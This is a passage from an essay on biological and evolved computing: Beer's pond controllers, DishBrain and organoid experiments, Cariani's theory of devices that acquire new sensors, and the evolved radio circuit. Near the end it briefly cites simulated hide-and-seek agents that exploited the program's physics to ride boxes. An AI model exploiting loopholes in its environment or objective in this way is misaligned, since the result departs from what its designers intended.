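where the *x* values are the sensor readings and the *w* values are weights that a computer adjusts until *y* matches the correct answer on a set of examples. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka did this with a tank of water. Motors turned recordings of spoken words into ripples, a camera filmed the surface, and a simple trained readout could distinguish "one" from "zero".

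This answers the first half of the coupling problem well. Beer could have used many photocells and calculated which readings were informative. But the water contained nothing alive, so the result does not show that a pond would work any better. The method also needs a system that responds in much the same way each time, which a tank of breeding organisms may not do. Finally, it needs examples with known answers, whereas Beer wanted the pond for situations in which nobody knew the answer.

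A fair test would give a living controller a task whose conditions change without warning, then compare it with a simple electronic homeostat and with random signals that have as much variety as the pond and pass through the same lamps, photocells and wiring. Pickering's reading would look much stronger if the pond recovered from the changes faster than both substitutes and the experimenters had not already built the right responses into the wiring. If the random signals did as well as the pond, the pond would be contributing only variety. If the pond succeeded only after its designers had worked out the correct response to each change, that would favour the view that coupling was the real problem.

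In the 1960s Beer himself turned to the viable system model, his name for a plan of how information flows in an organization, and from 1972 he set it out in three books. The model put human managers where the ponds would have gone, as the simulation at Templeborough had done. By Beer's count managers have less variety than a pond, but they can read charts and usually want their company to survive.

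### Neurons on electrodes

Most of the attention in living computation in 2025 and 2026 has gone to cultured neurons, which are much better suited to electrical connections than water fleas are. Neurons naturally receive and produce electrical signals, and the connections between them change with activity.

The best-documented experiment is probably DishBrain, which Brett Kagan and colleagues at the Australian company Cortical Labs and several universities described in the journal *Neuron* in 2022. They grew about 800,000 human or mouse brain cells on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simplified, one-paddle version of the video game *Pong*.

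Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the culture. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, indicated its distance from the paddle. The computer measured electrical activity in other regions of the culture and moved the paddle up or down depending on which region was more active.

After a hit, the electrodes delivered a short, regular burst of pulses. After a miss, they delivered four seconds of pulses at random places and times. The researchers chose this feedback because of a theory that neural networks change in ways that make their inputs more predictable. It also resembles Ashby's homeostat, which changed its settings at random after a bad result and kept them after a good one, although the neurons received random signals rather than random settings.

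The researchers analysed 399 sessions. In 239 of them, living cultures received signals about the ball as they played. The other 160 were controls, including 42 in which living cultures moved the paddle without receiving those signals. In 20-minute sessions, the neurons had longer rallies after the first five minutes than during them. When silence replaced the feedback, the cultures did not improve in the same way, so playing the game was not enough. The improvement was small in practical terms, and the average rally remained below two hits.

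DishBrain solved both halves of Beer's problem on a very small scale. The electrodes gave a repeatable connection between the culture and the game in each direction, and failure in the game affected the culture. But the researchers had chosen how to encode the ball's position and which activity moved the paddle, and a player can fail at *Pong* in very few ways. A rolling mill would need many more signals, and it would be harder to decide which activity should produce which action.

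Since then the equipment has improved faster than the evidence that cultured neurons can learn difficult tasks. In March 2025 Cortical Labs launched the CL1, a self-contained unit that can keep human neurons alive for up to six months while a customer's software stimulates and records them. Such a unit would have helped Beer, who struggled to culture *Euglena* at home, but its users must still work out which signals to send to the neurons.

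In 2026 Ash Robbins and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reported an experiment that addressed this question more directly. They used organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from mouse stem cells, to balance a simulated pole on a moving cart. Electrical pulses represented the angle of the pole, and the firing of selected neurons pushed the cart left or right. When performance was not improving, software stimulated a few neurons as training, tracked which choices of neurons had helped, and used those more often. With this method the organoids reached the researchers' standard for good performance in nearly half of the training cycles, compared with fewer than one in twenty when the software chose the neurons at random. The improvement faded during a 45-minute rest.

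The software found by trial and error which stimulation worked, so the researchers did not have to know beforehand. This lends some support to Pickering's reading, because better equipment and a systematic search overcame, for one simple task, a difficulty that had stopped Beer. But the search depended on a clear score, which was how long the pole stayed up, and Beer had never settled on one for his factory. The search also adjusted only the signals that the electrodes could deliver, so the organoids could not respond to anything the researchers had not connected.

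## Cariani's argument that such devices acquire new sensors

Peter Cariani, an American theorist who has also studied how the brain encodes pitch, argued that the thread network in Pask's ear differed in kind from machines that only learn, because it had built itself a sensor.

Cariani set out the general theory in his doctoral thesis, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions* (1989), which drew heavily on the work of the theoretical biologists Howard Pattee and Robert Rosen. He returned to the subject in "Emergence and Artificial Life" (1992) and applied the theory to Pask in "To Evolve an Ear" (1993).

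### Measurement, computation and action

Cariani divides the work of a device into three operations. Measurement changes an internal state in a way that depends on the surroundings. Computation reliably turns one internal state into another. Action uses an internal state to change the surroundings.

An automatic shop door measures, computes and acts. When a customer steps on a mat, a switch closes, which is a measurement. The switch starts a timer, which is a very simple computation, and a motor holds the door open until the timer runs out, which is an action.

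An observer could find the boundary between measurement and computation by recording what follows each internal state. An open switch may stay open or close, depending on whether anyone arrives, so this change is a measurement. A closed switch always starts the timer, which is a computation. Cariani calls this boundary an epistemic cut in a later conference abstract, *The functional organization of self-constructing observer-actors*.

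He also borrows three terms from the American philosopher Charles Morris. Semantics concerns how internal states relate to the world, syntactics how they relate to one another, and pragmatics how they relate to the device's purposes. If the mat were moved from the shop entrance to the car park, the closed switch would mean that someone was in the car park. This would change the semantics but not the syntactics, because the switch would still start the timer.

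### Three classes of device

The shop door is a fixed device. It measures and responds in the same way however well or badly it serves the customers.

A syntactically adaptive device changes how it processes its inputs but keeps the same sensors. The thesis calls such devices computationally adaptive. Pask's light show Musicolour belongs to this class because it retuned its filters but always used the same microphone. Cariani puts nearly all trainable machines in this class.

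A semantically adaptive device changes its sensors or its effectors, the parts through which it acts, and so changes what its internal states refer to. The change has to depend on how well the device performs, so a thermostat whose metal strip rusts has not adapted, even though its sensor has changed. Cariani compares semantically adaptive devices to species that evolve new sense organs.

Cariani classed the ear among devices that acquire new sensors because, on Pask's account, rewarded growth had produced a sound-sensitive part that nobody had designed. Soler-Adillon and Penny note in *Self-organization and novelty* that Pask's electrochemical devices are the only artificial example Cariani identifies in his writings.

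The later abstract describes three levels of adaptation. If a shop door learned to stay open for six seconds instead of five, it would be steering, or adjusting an amount. If it learned to ignore the mat at night, it would be switching between responses it already had. The third level is creating new alternatives through new hardware. Cariani says that Pask's device did this and so gained new dimensions along which it could make distinctions. A network that responds only to weak and strong acid can distinguish two situations. If it also responds to low and high tones, it can distinguish four, and a finer scale of acidity would not have let it tell the tones apart.

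### When the observer's model stops working

Cariani needed a way for an observer to recognize a new sensor, and he based it on emergence. His thesis distinguishes three of the senses in which scientists use that word. In computational emergence, simple rules in a program produce complicated patterns. In thermodynamic emergence, a flow of energy creates order in a physical system, as when a heated liquid forms regular circulating cells. The growth of iron threads is thermodynamic emergence, but threads could form an elaborate network without sensing anything new.

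Cariani preferred to define emergence relative to an observer's model of a device. The observer chooses what to measure, records how the device behaves, and builds a model that predicts its behavior. If the device later departs from those predictions, the observer looks for the smallest change to the model that makes them accurate again.

Suppose an observer of a thread network measures only the acidity and the output current. At first the output is always high in weak acid and low in strong acid, so a model that predicts this pattern is always right. After some training, the pattern reverses. The observer can correct the model by swapping its two predictions, without measuring anything new. Cariani calls this combinatoric emergence, because the device has combined existing elements in a new way.

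Now suppose training has a different result. The output is still always low in strong acid, but in weak acid it is high only half the time. If the two acid levels are equally common, the best model using acidity alone is right 75% of the time. The observer then notices that in weak acid the output is high whenever a low tone plays and low whenever a high tone plays. Adding the tone to the model makes it right every time again. Cariani calls this creative emergence because the observer had to add a new observable, meaning a quantity he can measure.

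The observer can draw this conclusion only if adding the tone restores his predictions. A loose wire would also ruin them, but adding the tone would not fix that. He also needs to check whether a record of past acidity would restore them instead. With Pask's coloured lamps seen through a red filter, remembering the previous state was enough, without a new observable.

### Why computation cannot replace a missing sensor

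Cariani argues that pure computation can produce new combinations of a device's existing elements but cannot produce new elements. For sensors, information theory gives an exact version of this claim. The information that a reading R carries about a tone T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tone before the device takes a reading, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty afterwards. With two equally likely tones, H(T) is 1 bit.

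Suppose a device turns R into an output Z. It may use any formula, any amount of computing power and any supply of random numbers, provided that R is its only source of information about the tone. Someone who already knows R learns nothing more about the tone from Z, so R and Z together carry exactly as much information as R alone. Since Z alone cannot carry more than the two together,

I(T; Z) ≤ I(T; R)

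Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.

In a world with two equally likely tones, low and high, there are also two equally likely levels of acidity, weak and strong, which are independent of the tones. Whether a perfect acidity sensor reads "weak" or "strong", the two tones remain equally likely. H(T | R) is therefore still 1 bit, so the sensor supplies 1 − 1 = 0 bits about the tone.

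| Readings available to the device | Information about the tone | Information about tone and acidity together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Acidity | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Acidity, processed in any way | 0 bits | At most 1 bit |
| Acidity and vibration | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The perfect vibration sensor in the last row adds 1 bit, which is all the information there is about the tone. Better processing alone could not have supplied it.

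The acidity reading carries zero information about the tone only if the two are independent. If strong acid accompanied the high tone three times out of four, and weak acid accompanied the low tone equally often, the reading would carry about 0.19 bits about the tone. A device with only an acidity sensor could then guess the tone correctly 75% of the time, and an experimenter who overlooked the correlation might conclude that the device could hear.

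The limit also applies to all of a device's readings together, not to each one separately. Suppose one sensor shows only whether the tone and the acid match, where a match is either a high tone with strong acid or a low tone with weak acid. Alone, this sensor carries no information about the tone. But if a second sensor shows that the acid is strong, a match means that the tone is high. The device can therefore determine the tone completely by computing it from both readings, even though neither sensor can detect it alone.

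Cariani uses colour vision to make a similar point. An eye with one type of light receptor may respond equally to a dim green light and a brighter red one, and no later processing can separate them. A second type of receptor, with a different sensitivity to the two colours, lets the eye tell them apart. He has also applied the argument to artificial limbs that learn from their users. If the limb has no sensors for touch or for its own position, training cannot supply the missing readings, so the designer has to foresee which sensors the limb will need.

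Computation still matters. A program that turns a recording of speech into text adds no information about what the speaker said, but the text is much easier to search. A syntactically adaptive device can likewise make information about a variable easier to use, even one its designer never thought about, if the device's readings already contain some trace of that variable.

### Epistemic autonomy and Pask's relevance criteria

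Cariani calls a device epistemically autonomous to the extent that it can create new observables for itself. The shop door has no such autonomy, because its designer decided what it could detect. Neither does a trained handwriting recognizer, however accurate, because it receives images of the page only through a camera that somebody else chose.

Soler-Adillon and Penny connect epistemic autonomy with structural autonomy, a device's ability to build its own parts. Pask's network could in principle gain new observables because it grew its own threads. Both kinds of autonomy come in degrees. The network could grow only structures that iron can form, and it could become sensitive only to things that physically affect the dish.

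Cariani's idea clearly owes much to Pask, who said in 1959 that thread networks "can alter their own relevance criteria". Bird and Di Paolo quote his explanation that a network does this by building sense organs and keeping or changing its relationship with the environment depending on the reward. But Pask used "relevance criteria" more loosely than Cariani used "observable". In the same paper, he wrote that a natural historian, such as an animal trainer, adopts whatever relevance criteria allow him to interact with the system.

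A system can change what it treats as relevant without acquiring a new sensor. An animal trainer may stop watching an elephant's trunk and start watching its ears, though he could see both all along. A network that already responds to temperature and acidity may come to ignore one of them. Cariani would count neither change as acquiring a new sensor, because the system must become able to make distinctions it could not make before.

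Pask and Cariani also used the observer differently. Often revising his classifications may help the natural historian train a network, but it works poorly for Cariani's test, which requires the observer to keep one model fixed long enough to see it fail. An observer who changes his model every few minutes cannot easily tell whether the network has gained a sensor or he has changed his mind.

### Was the sensor there from the beginning?

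Iron threads respond slightly to vibration before training, so a critic can argue that Pask amplified a sensor rather than created one.

One reply is that every sense organ began this way. Light-sensitive molecules existed before eyes, but few people would conclude that evolution merely amplified an eye that was already there. Cariani's account of meaning supports this reply, because it ties the meaning of a distinction to its consequences for the system that makes it. If a thread trembles when a lorry passes but this affects nothing else the network does, the network has not distinguished traffic from silence.

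The reply works well if the trembling has no effect on the electrodes. The electrical output then carries 0 bits about the tone, so no circuit connected to it could recover any information about the tone. If growth later raises the figure to 0.5 bits, processing the output could not have produced that increase.

The critic has a better case if the untrained output already contained a faint signal. If one reading of the output identifies the tone correctly 51% of the time, it provides only about 0.0003 bits of information. But if the tone stays the same and the errors in successive readings are independent, a majority vote over about 4,100 readings will be right about 90% of the time. At ten readings a second, this takes less than seven minutes. An ordinary electronic counter could take this vote without any growth.

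Growth might still be the better method. If it raised the accuracy of a single reading from 51% to 90%, each reading would give the network about 0.53 bits, and the network could follow a tone that changed every second. No processing could extract that much from one of the old readings. But it would be more accurate to say that the network had improved a poor sensor than that it had created one.

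The ear's place in Cariani's classification depends on how much information about the tone reached the electrodes before training. Pask did not report testing an untrained network, so that amount is unknown.

### New to whom?

Cariani accepts that emergence depends on the observer's model, and he calls it "emergence relative to a model". An observer whose model included vibration from the start would not have needed to add it. The critic concludes that the new sensor exists only in the observer's description of the device.

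This criticism is partly right. Suppose a manufacturer sells a machine with a hidden microphone that switches on after a week. The buyer's model of the machine's behavior will then fail, and he can fix the model only by including sound. Judged by prediction alone, the machine has gained a sensor, although it has built nothing. The observer therefore also needs evidence that the device's structure changed and that the change produced the new response. He could get it by testing the device with different sounds before training and removing the new part afterwards.

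The position of the epistemic cut is more of a problem, because it affects whether a change counts as syntactic or semantic. If one treats Musicolour's microphone as the sensor and its filters as part of the computation, retuning a filter is syntactic adaptation. But if one treats each filter, together with the microphone, as a sensor for one band of frequencies, retuning it changes what its output refers to. Musicolour would then count as semantically adaptive, even though the machine itself is the same.

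Recent work on robots raises the same difficulty. *Metasensor* (2024) proposes a layer that searches for the best interpretation of a robot's input signals and passes the result to the robot's controller. The paper presents this as a form of sensor evolution. The layer can pass on only what the physical sensors have detected, so although its signals may be new to the controller, the change is syntactic for the robot as a whole.

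The information limit suggests that in such cases it is sensible to draw the cut as close to the outside world as possible. Musicolour's filters could not extract more information about the room than the microphone's signal contained. A second microphone elsewhere in the room could have raised that limit.

Cariani does not always follow this rule. He has suggested that groups of neurons could act as sensors for signals inside the brain, and that the brain forms new concepts when such groups produce new types of signal. This may explain concepts well, but these internal sensors cannot add to the information about the outside world that the sense organs supply. If they count as new sensors, Musicolour's retuned filters probably should too, and the second and third classes become much harder to tell apart.

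Others who study novelty also accept that it depends on a model. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) builds on a definition of open-ended evolution in terms of models and meta-models. In open-ended evolution, new kinds of thing keep appearing. A meta-model specifies what kinds of thing a model may contain. For engineers, the obvious starting model is the designer's own list of inputs. A response to something outside that list is worth knowing about even if a better-informed physicist would have expected it.

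### A complete physical model

A related objection is that an observer with a complete physical description of the dish would never need to add a variable. The description would include the position of every atom in the threads and the liquid, so it would include vibration from the beginning. The observer could use it to predict the network's behaviour before, during and after training.

Pask had already conceded a version of this when he told Newell that his distinction between two kinds of observer existed only because observers have limits. Cariani's philosophy suggests a more radical reply. He denies that anyone can know a world apart from what measuring devices and senses reveal, so for him the complete description is unavailable even in principle.

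A sensor is a relationship between variables, so a new sensor does not require a new variable. The complete description includes both the tone and the output current throughout. Before training, the current might be the same whichever tone is playing, and afterwards it might differ. The information that the current carries about the tone would rise from 0 bits to 1. The all-knowing observer could calculate this rise and tell when the sensor formed, even though it would not surprise him.

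This answer changes Cariani's account slightly by treating a model's failure as a way for an ordinary observer to discover a new sensor, rather than as what makes the sensor new. The change seems worth making because it also deals with the case of the hidden microphone. The all-knowing observer would see that the microphone had been there all week and that a timer had merely connected it.

### What the trainer supplied

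A trainer made sound matter to Pask's network by rewarding correct responses with extra current. To do this, he had to distinguish the tones himself. While the rewards continue, the network may simply be copying his distinction, because a current that rises for every high tone and falls for every low one carries 1 bit of information about the tone.

If the network still tells the tones apart when the current is constant, the information must come from some physical effect of the sound or of the equipment that produces it, not from the reward. The trainer chose what the network should detect but not how, and could have rewarded it for hearing without knowing that fibrils existed.

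The network's autonomy was limited, as the objection implies, because the trainer decided what counted as success. In Morris's terms, he supplied the pragmatics. Soler-Adillon and Penny say that the device could choose its own relevance criteria, which is too strong if it means that the device decided what was worth hearing. The trainer could have rewarded a response to magnets instead, and nothing in the network would have favored sound.

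In natural selection, no trainer decides that an animal should hear. Hearing spreads if the animals that can hear leave more offspring. But the environment still determines what counts as success, and the animal does not choose it. If epistemic autonomy required a system to invent its own standard of success, evolution would not produce it either. It seems better to keep Cariani's narrower meaning of the term, the ability to create new observables, and to treat the choice of goals as a separate question.

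### Can a simulation grow a sensor?

Cariani argued in his thesis that computers have no emergent behaviour because they are fully specified, digital and symbolic, while living things can have it because they also contain analog, non-symbolic processes. He therefore recommended building robots that evolve physically, as an alternative to purely computational methods.

Suppose programmers simulate a thread dish, including the effect of simulated sound on the threads, and reward the simulated network until its output distinguishes two simulated tones. An observer who watches only the simulated acidity and current will find that his model fails unless he adds the tone to it. By the test of emergence relative to a model, the simulated network has acquired a sensor.

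Cariani can answer that this observer has an incomplete model. The programmers can read the program, which already contains a variable for the tone and fixed rules for everything that follows. Cariani accepts that a computation can seem to create something new to an observer who can't see all of its states, but he doesn't think it can seem that way to someone who sees them all.

Cariani is now relying on the complete physical model himself. If a complete description rules out a new sensor in the program, it should rule one out in the dish as well. Cariani treats them differently because complete predictive models can exist for artefacts but do not exist for most natural systems, whose structure is ill-defined. This is a real practical difference, since a program can be printed out in full, unlike a dish of ferrous sulphate. But it is a difference in what people know about the two networks,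 and it is hard to see why that should determine whether either has grown a sensor. Even with a complete listing, programmers often can't foresee what a program will do without running it.

A better argument against simulations is that they contain only the variables their programmers put in. If the program has equations only for electric current and the deposition of iron, there is no simulated sound for a network to learn to hear. If the programmers add sound, they have foreseen the variable that the network was supposed to discover. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* makes the related point that artificial life research has concentrated on the evolution of information processing. In the program Avida, for example, digital organisms evolve the ability to solve logic functions. Biological evolution has also produced new sensors and effectors, in a physical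 and chemical medium that offered far more possibilities.

Even this argument isn't conclusive. Programmers could simulate the liquid as a vast number of particles that repel one another. Pressure waves would then travel through it even though nobody had written an equation for sound, and a simulated network might come to use them. The calculation would be enormous, and the network could use only effects that followed from the programmed forces. But the programmers might not have foreseen those effects, and Pask was interested in real materials because they could produce effects that nobody had foreseen.

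No simulation can detect sound in the real room unless something connects it to the room. Without that connection, its output carries no information about the real tone, however realistic the simulated fibrils are. Pattee made this point in a passage quoted in Cariani's thesis and reproduced in *that which moves does not move by counting*: "We are not warmed by the simulation of thermal motions." If the programmers attach a microphone, the program can receive real sound, but only through a sensor they chose.

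A simulated network can therefore meet Cariani's criterion for its simulated world but not, by itself, for the real one. Cariani suggests that a computational system can get past its limits by working with people who supply new ideas, using adaptable sensors and effectors in the outside world, or including analog processes of its own. A computer is also a physical object whose components respond to heat and interference, so it is not perfectly symbolic in practice. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues (2003) applied Cariani's classification to two physical systems that they describe as constructing their own sensors, including a circuit that evolved into a radio receiver.

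Some later uses of Cariani's ideas are looser. In an interview, *The Art of Making Things Evolve*, the complex-systems researcher Hiroki Sayama contrasts generative AI models trained on fixed datasets with a system that would develop ideas through its own explorations, which he identifies with what Cariani called adaptive semantics. But by Cariani's classification, a robot that explores a new city with its old camera is still only syntactically adaptive, even if it collects new data. To be semantically adaptive, it would have to change the camera or grow something else that responds to the city.

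### If Pask was mistaken about the ear

Soler-Adillon and Penny describe Pask's device as proof that artificial systems can evolve their own sensors. That proof is only as strong as the evidence about the device, which consists mainly of Pask's brief report and Beer's memoir. Cariani's classification can still show what each of the main explanations of what happened in the dish would imply.

| What happened in the dish | Class of device |
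|---|---|
| Sound moved the threads, and rewarded growth brought information about the tone to the electrodes for the first time | Semantically adaptive, with a new sensor for vibration |
| The loudspeaker's circuit caused electrical interference, and rewarded growth made the network able to detect it | Semantically adaptive, with a new sensor for interference |
| A wire carried the microphone's signal to the electrodes, and the network learned to use it | Syntactically adaptive |
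| An untrained network could already tell the tones apart equally well | No new sensor |

If the network had learned to detect interference, as in the second row, Pask would have been wrong to call it an ear. It would still have acquired a sensor that nobody designed, so Cariani would have been right that such devices can acquire new sensors, but wrong about what this one sensed.

If either of the last two explanations is correct, Cariani loses his only artificial example and his evidence that a few hours of rewarded growth can be enough to produce a new sensor. His theory would then describe machines that nobody had shown to exist by 1960, although one could still argue that they were possible.

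By the data-processing inequality, a device whose readings carry no information about a variable cannot detect it through further computation. This is true whether or not any of Pask's dishes ever responded to sound. The division into measurement, computation and action is also still valid, provided that the observer says where he has drawn the cut. The test of a failing model is still valid too, but it must also require that the device's structure has changed.

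It also remains possible for a system to acquire new sensors, because living things provide much better evidence for this than Pask's device does. Eyes and ears evolved without a designer. But evolution worked on huge populations over millions of years, whereas Pask reported training his device in about half a day. The biological evidence does not make such speed any more likely.

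## A circuit that evolved into a radio receiver

Beer wrote in 2001 that the ear might have been the first device of its kind and that nobody had ever mentioned another to him, a remark Bird and Di Paolo quote. The following year, Bird and Layzell (2002) described what they considered the second in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. Paul Layzell had used artificial evolution to search for circuits that oscillate, and some of the high-scoring circuits turned out to be picking up radio signals from computers in the laboratory. Jon Bird, his co-author, later wrote about Pask's machines.

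### The Evolvable Motherboard

Layzell built the board for these experiments, the Evolvable Motherboard, at the University of Sussex. It is a triangular grid of wires with electronic switches at the crossings, and each closed switch joins two wires. Transistors or other components plug into the grid on small boards. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, put the number of switches at about 1,500, enough for more than 10⁴⁰⁰ different circuits. A computer could set up any one of them in less than a thousandth of a second.

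Other researchers were evolving circuits on commercial chips, whose insides they could not probe. Layzell wanted a board on which he could measure almost any point. The exceptions were the switches, which sat inside sealed chips. A closed switch had about 50 ohms of resistance and a little capacitance, which a circuit could use. In one early run, a poor logic gate became usable mainly because evolution closed several switches in parallel, which together had less resistance than one.

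### Scoring an oscillator

An oscillator produces a regularly repeating signal. Engineers usually set its timing with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor over a time roughly equal to the resistance multiplied by the capacitance. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell wanted to reach a precise 25 kilohertz without them.

At 25 kilohertz each cycle lasts 40 microseconds. A board like this has some stray capacitance between its wires. If that were 10 picofarads (an illustrative figure), a delay of 40 microseconds would require a resistance of 4 million ohms, far more than a few closed switches could supply, so an ordinary design would not have worked.

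The search used ten bipolar transistors and a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates breeding. A string of bits describes each circuit's switch settings. The program tests every circuit in a population, ranks them by score and gives higher-ranked circuits a better chance of breeding. It makes a new string by joining the first part of one parent's to the last part of another's, then changes some bits at random. It copies the best circuit unchanged into the next generation. Bird and Layzell did not state the population size for the oscillator runs, but an earlier experiment by Layzell with ten transistors on the same board used 50 circuits.

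After setting up a circuit, the computer waited 5 milliseconds and then took 20 readings of the output, 100 microseconds apart. When the average frequency *f* was above 60 hertz, the score was

score = a + k (f_min / f_max) (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the average amplitude, or strength, of the output, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings, and f_target is 25 kilohertz. The constant *k* converts frequency to volts, so that 25 kilohertz corresponds to 3. A steady signal at 25 kilohertz adds 3 to the amplitude, and a steady one at 20 kilohertz adds 2.4. A signal that averages 25 kilohertz but wanders between 20 and 30 adds only 2. At 60 hertz or below, the score is the amplitude alone.

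Layzell's first attempts rewarded only oscillation and failed, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and the runs had nothing to build on. He then rewarded amplitude, even if the output was only noise. He set the threshold at 60 hertz to keep mains hum from counting as oscillation. This was a sensible precaution against the kind of interference that may explain Pask's result with 50 and 100 hertz, but it did not exclude interference at higher frequencies.

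Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Layzell could not establish exactly how they worked. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30%.

### How some circuits received radio signals

Other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The 20 readings covered 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, so a signal could hold steady long enough to score well and then drift. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs.

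The scoring rule may explain how this developed. A circuit that amplified noise scored higher than one with no output. Once it amplified a stray signal above 10 millivolts, the equipment could measure the signal's frequency, and the circuit began to score on the second part of the rule too. Bird and Layzell did not say which part of the PCs produced the signals, but a standard VGA monitor of the time drew its lines at about 31.5 kilohertz. A steady signal at that frequency would have added 2.2 of the possible 3, even though the circuit did not generate the signal itself.

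The aerial was made of copper tracks printed on the board, which led to an open switch. An engineer would normally treat an open switch as no connection, but these switches had a finite impedance of at least 100 million ohms. Such a high impedance suits a small aerial, which can supply hardly any current. For example, if the aerial picked up a 25-kilohertz signal through a capacitance of 1 picofarad, the capacitance would oppose the current about as much as a 6.4-million-ohm resistor. An input of 100 million ohms would receive nearly the whole voltage, while an input of 1,000 ohms would receive about one part in 6,000.

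Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance with a test. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the steady output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board. It stayed high while the person remained there and fell if the person was earthed. Graham-Rowe's *New Scientist* report *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (2002) adds that the two researchers traced the aerial to one long track after exhaustive testing. Bird suspected that a single mutation had let the radio frequencies in.

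The paper does not report a test with the PCs switched off. Putting an earthed metal box over the board would have been another good test, since a real oscillator would have kept running while a radio lost its signal. The computer controlling the experiment was also wired to the board, so some of the signal could have arrived through the cables instead of the air. The hand test still makes an aerial quite likely, and even a signal from the cables would have entered the circuit by a route that nobody had intended as an input.

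### Soldering irons and oscilloscopes

Some of the real oscillators depended on their surroundings in other ways. They stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. When the computer set up such a circuit again, the circuit worked whether the iron was on or off. But it failed if the computer set the switches in a different order, perhaps because the original order had left charge somewhere in the circuit.

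One of Layzell's earlier circuits, a logic gate, had no connection to the zero-volt supply line. It used the oscilloscope that was measuring it as a path to zero volts, and it stopped working when he unplugged the instrument.

Calling these circuits sensors would be misleading, because the oscilloscope served as an extra resistor and the soldering iron's only known effect was to stop the oscillators. In the radios, by contrast, a changing external signal produced the output that earned the score.

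The same distinction applies to a better-known circuit that Thompson evolved on a commercial chip (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). The circuit could distinguish a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one without a clock, but it worked only on the part of the chip where it had evolved and within about 5°C of its usual temperature. It used the chip's physics in ways no engineer had planned, but both signals arrived through an input that Thompson had provided.

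### What a new sensor needs

Bird and Layzell argue that selection can turn a device's parts into a new sensor only if the device operates in the physical world, its parts have no fixed functions, and those parts respond to many kinds of outside influence. Pask's light show Musicolour was a physical machine, but each of its filters had only one function. On the Evolvable Motherboard, a track meant to connect components could also serve as an aerial.

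They compare this to the evolution of the mammalian ear. One of the bones that now conduct sound was part of the gill apparatus in fish and later propped up the jaw. In land animals it gradually became finer, less firmly attached, and better at transmitting vibrations.

The three conditions are not enough, since the same board also produced ordinary oscillators. The score must also favour circuits that respond to something outside them, as Layzell's reward for amplitude accidentally did.

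Bird and Layzell think a simulation cannot meet these conditions because, like a simulated thread dish, it contains only what its programmers put in. To evolve the radio in a simulation, Layzell would have had to include the PCs, the tracks' behaviour as aerials and the tiny current through an open switch, and he had no reason to think of any of them. He did simulate the successful oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected to find in them, but the simulated circuits failed to oscillate, so he had evidently left out something that mattered even though he had the working circuits to examine.

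Bird and Layzell call the evolution of a new sensor in simulation "practically" impossible. The qualification matters because programs can surprise their programmers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the example of a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers gained a new way of moving, though not a new sense. They learned to ride on top of boxes to reach the hiders, because the program let them push themselves along without touching the ground.

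Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, accepts that organisms in most artificial systems cannot evolve ways of interacting beyond those the designer provides. He attributes this partly to the rigid structure designers give them, and proposes a model with a softer boundary between organism and environment. This might let a simulated organism use more of its simulated world, but that world would still have lacked the radio signals.

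### The radio and the ear

| | Pask's ear | The evolved radio |
|---|---|---|
| How the sensor arose | Threads grew and dissolved in one dish | A program bred switch settings that joined existing parts |
| What earned a reward | A response to sound | A strong output with a steady frequency near 25 kilohertz |
| Was sensing the aim? | Yes | No |
| Evidence | Pask's brief answer at a conference and Beer's memoir | A paper with the components, scoring rule, output voltages and hand test |

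The radio is better evidence than Pask's ear that an artificial system can acquire a sensor nobody designed. Its makers described the experiment in enough detail for another laboratory to attempt it. Pask and Beer wanted their network to respond to sound, so they were more likely to see a response that was not there. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, and he found the radio reception when he checked circuits that seemed to have succeeded.

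The radio circuits did less as sensors than Pask's network. Pask reported that his network could tell two tones apart, whereas the radio circuits only amplified whatever signal reached them. They also grew nothing; evolution connected a copper track that had been on the board from the beginning. This still differs from a timer switching on the hidden microphone, because a manufacturer makes a microphone to detect sound, whereas nobody had made the track to detect anything. It became useful as an aerial only in combination with the open switch and the transistors.

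Bird and Layzell describe both devices as epistemically autonomous, Cariani's term for devices that can create new observables. The term fits the radio only if the computer that evolved the circuits counts as part of the device. Once the computer stopped changing the switches, the radio belonged to Cariani's class of fixed devices. Pask's dish made more of the changes itself, because its material grew in response to the reward, although a trainer still had to supply the reward.

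The radio also makes it less surprising that a sensor could develop quickly. Layzell told *New Scientist* that a clear winner emerged after several thousand generations. Each test took about 8 milliseconds, so testing a population of 50 would take 0.4 seconds per generation, or 20 minutes for 3,000 generations, excluding breeding time. The actual population size is unknown, so these figures are only illustrative. They suggest that half a day would have been ample for a search on the board, but we can infer little from them about Pask's threads, which had to grow and dissolve between trials.

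### Later cases

Unplanned sensors seem to have remained very rare in physical devices. In August 2026 Dharna and colleagues published 26 accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions, most of them newly documented. Their example from evolved hardware was still the radio of 2002. In robotics, evolution has mostly been limited to options the designer provided. *Metasensor* observes that evolving a robot's sensors often means choosing a combination from a library the designer supplied.

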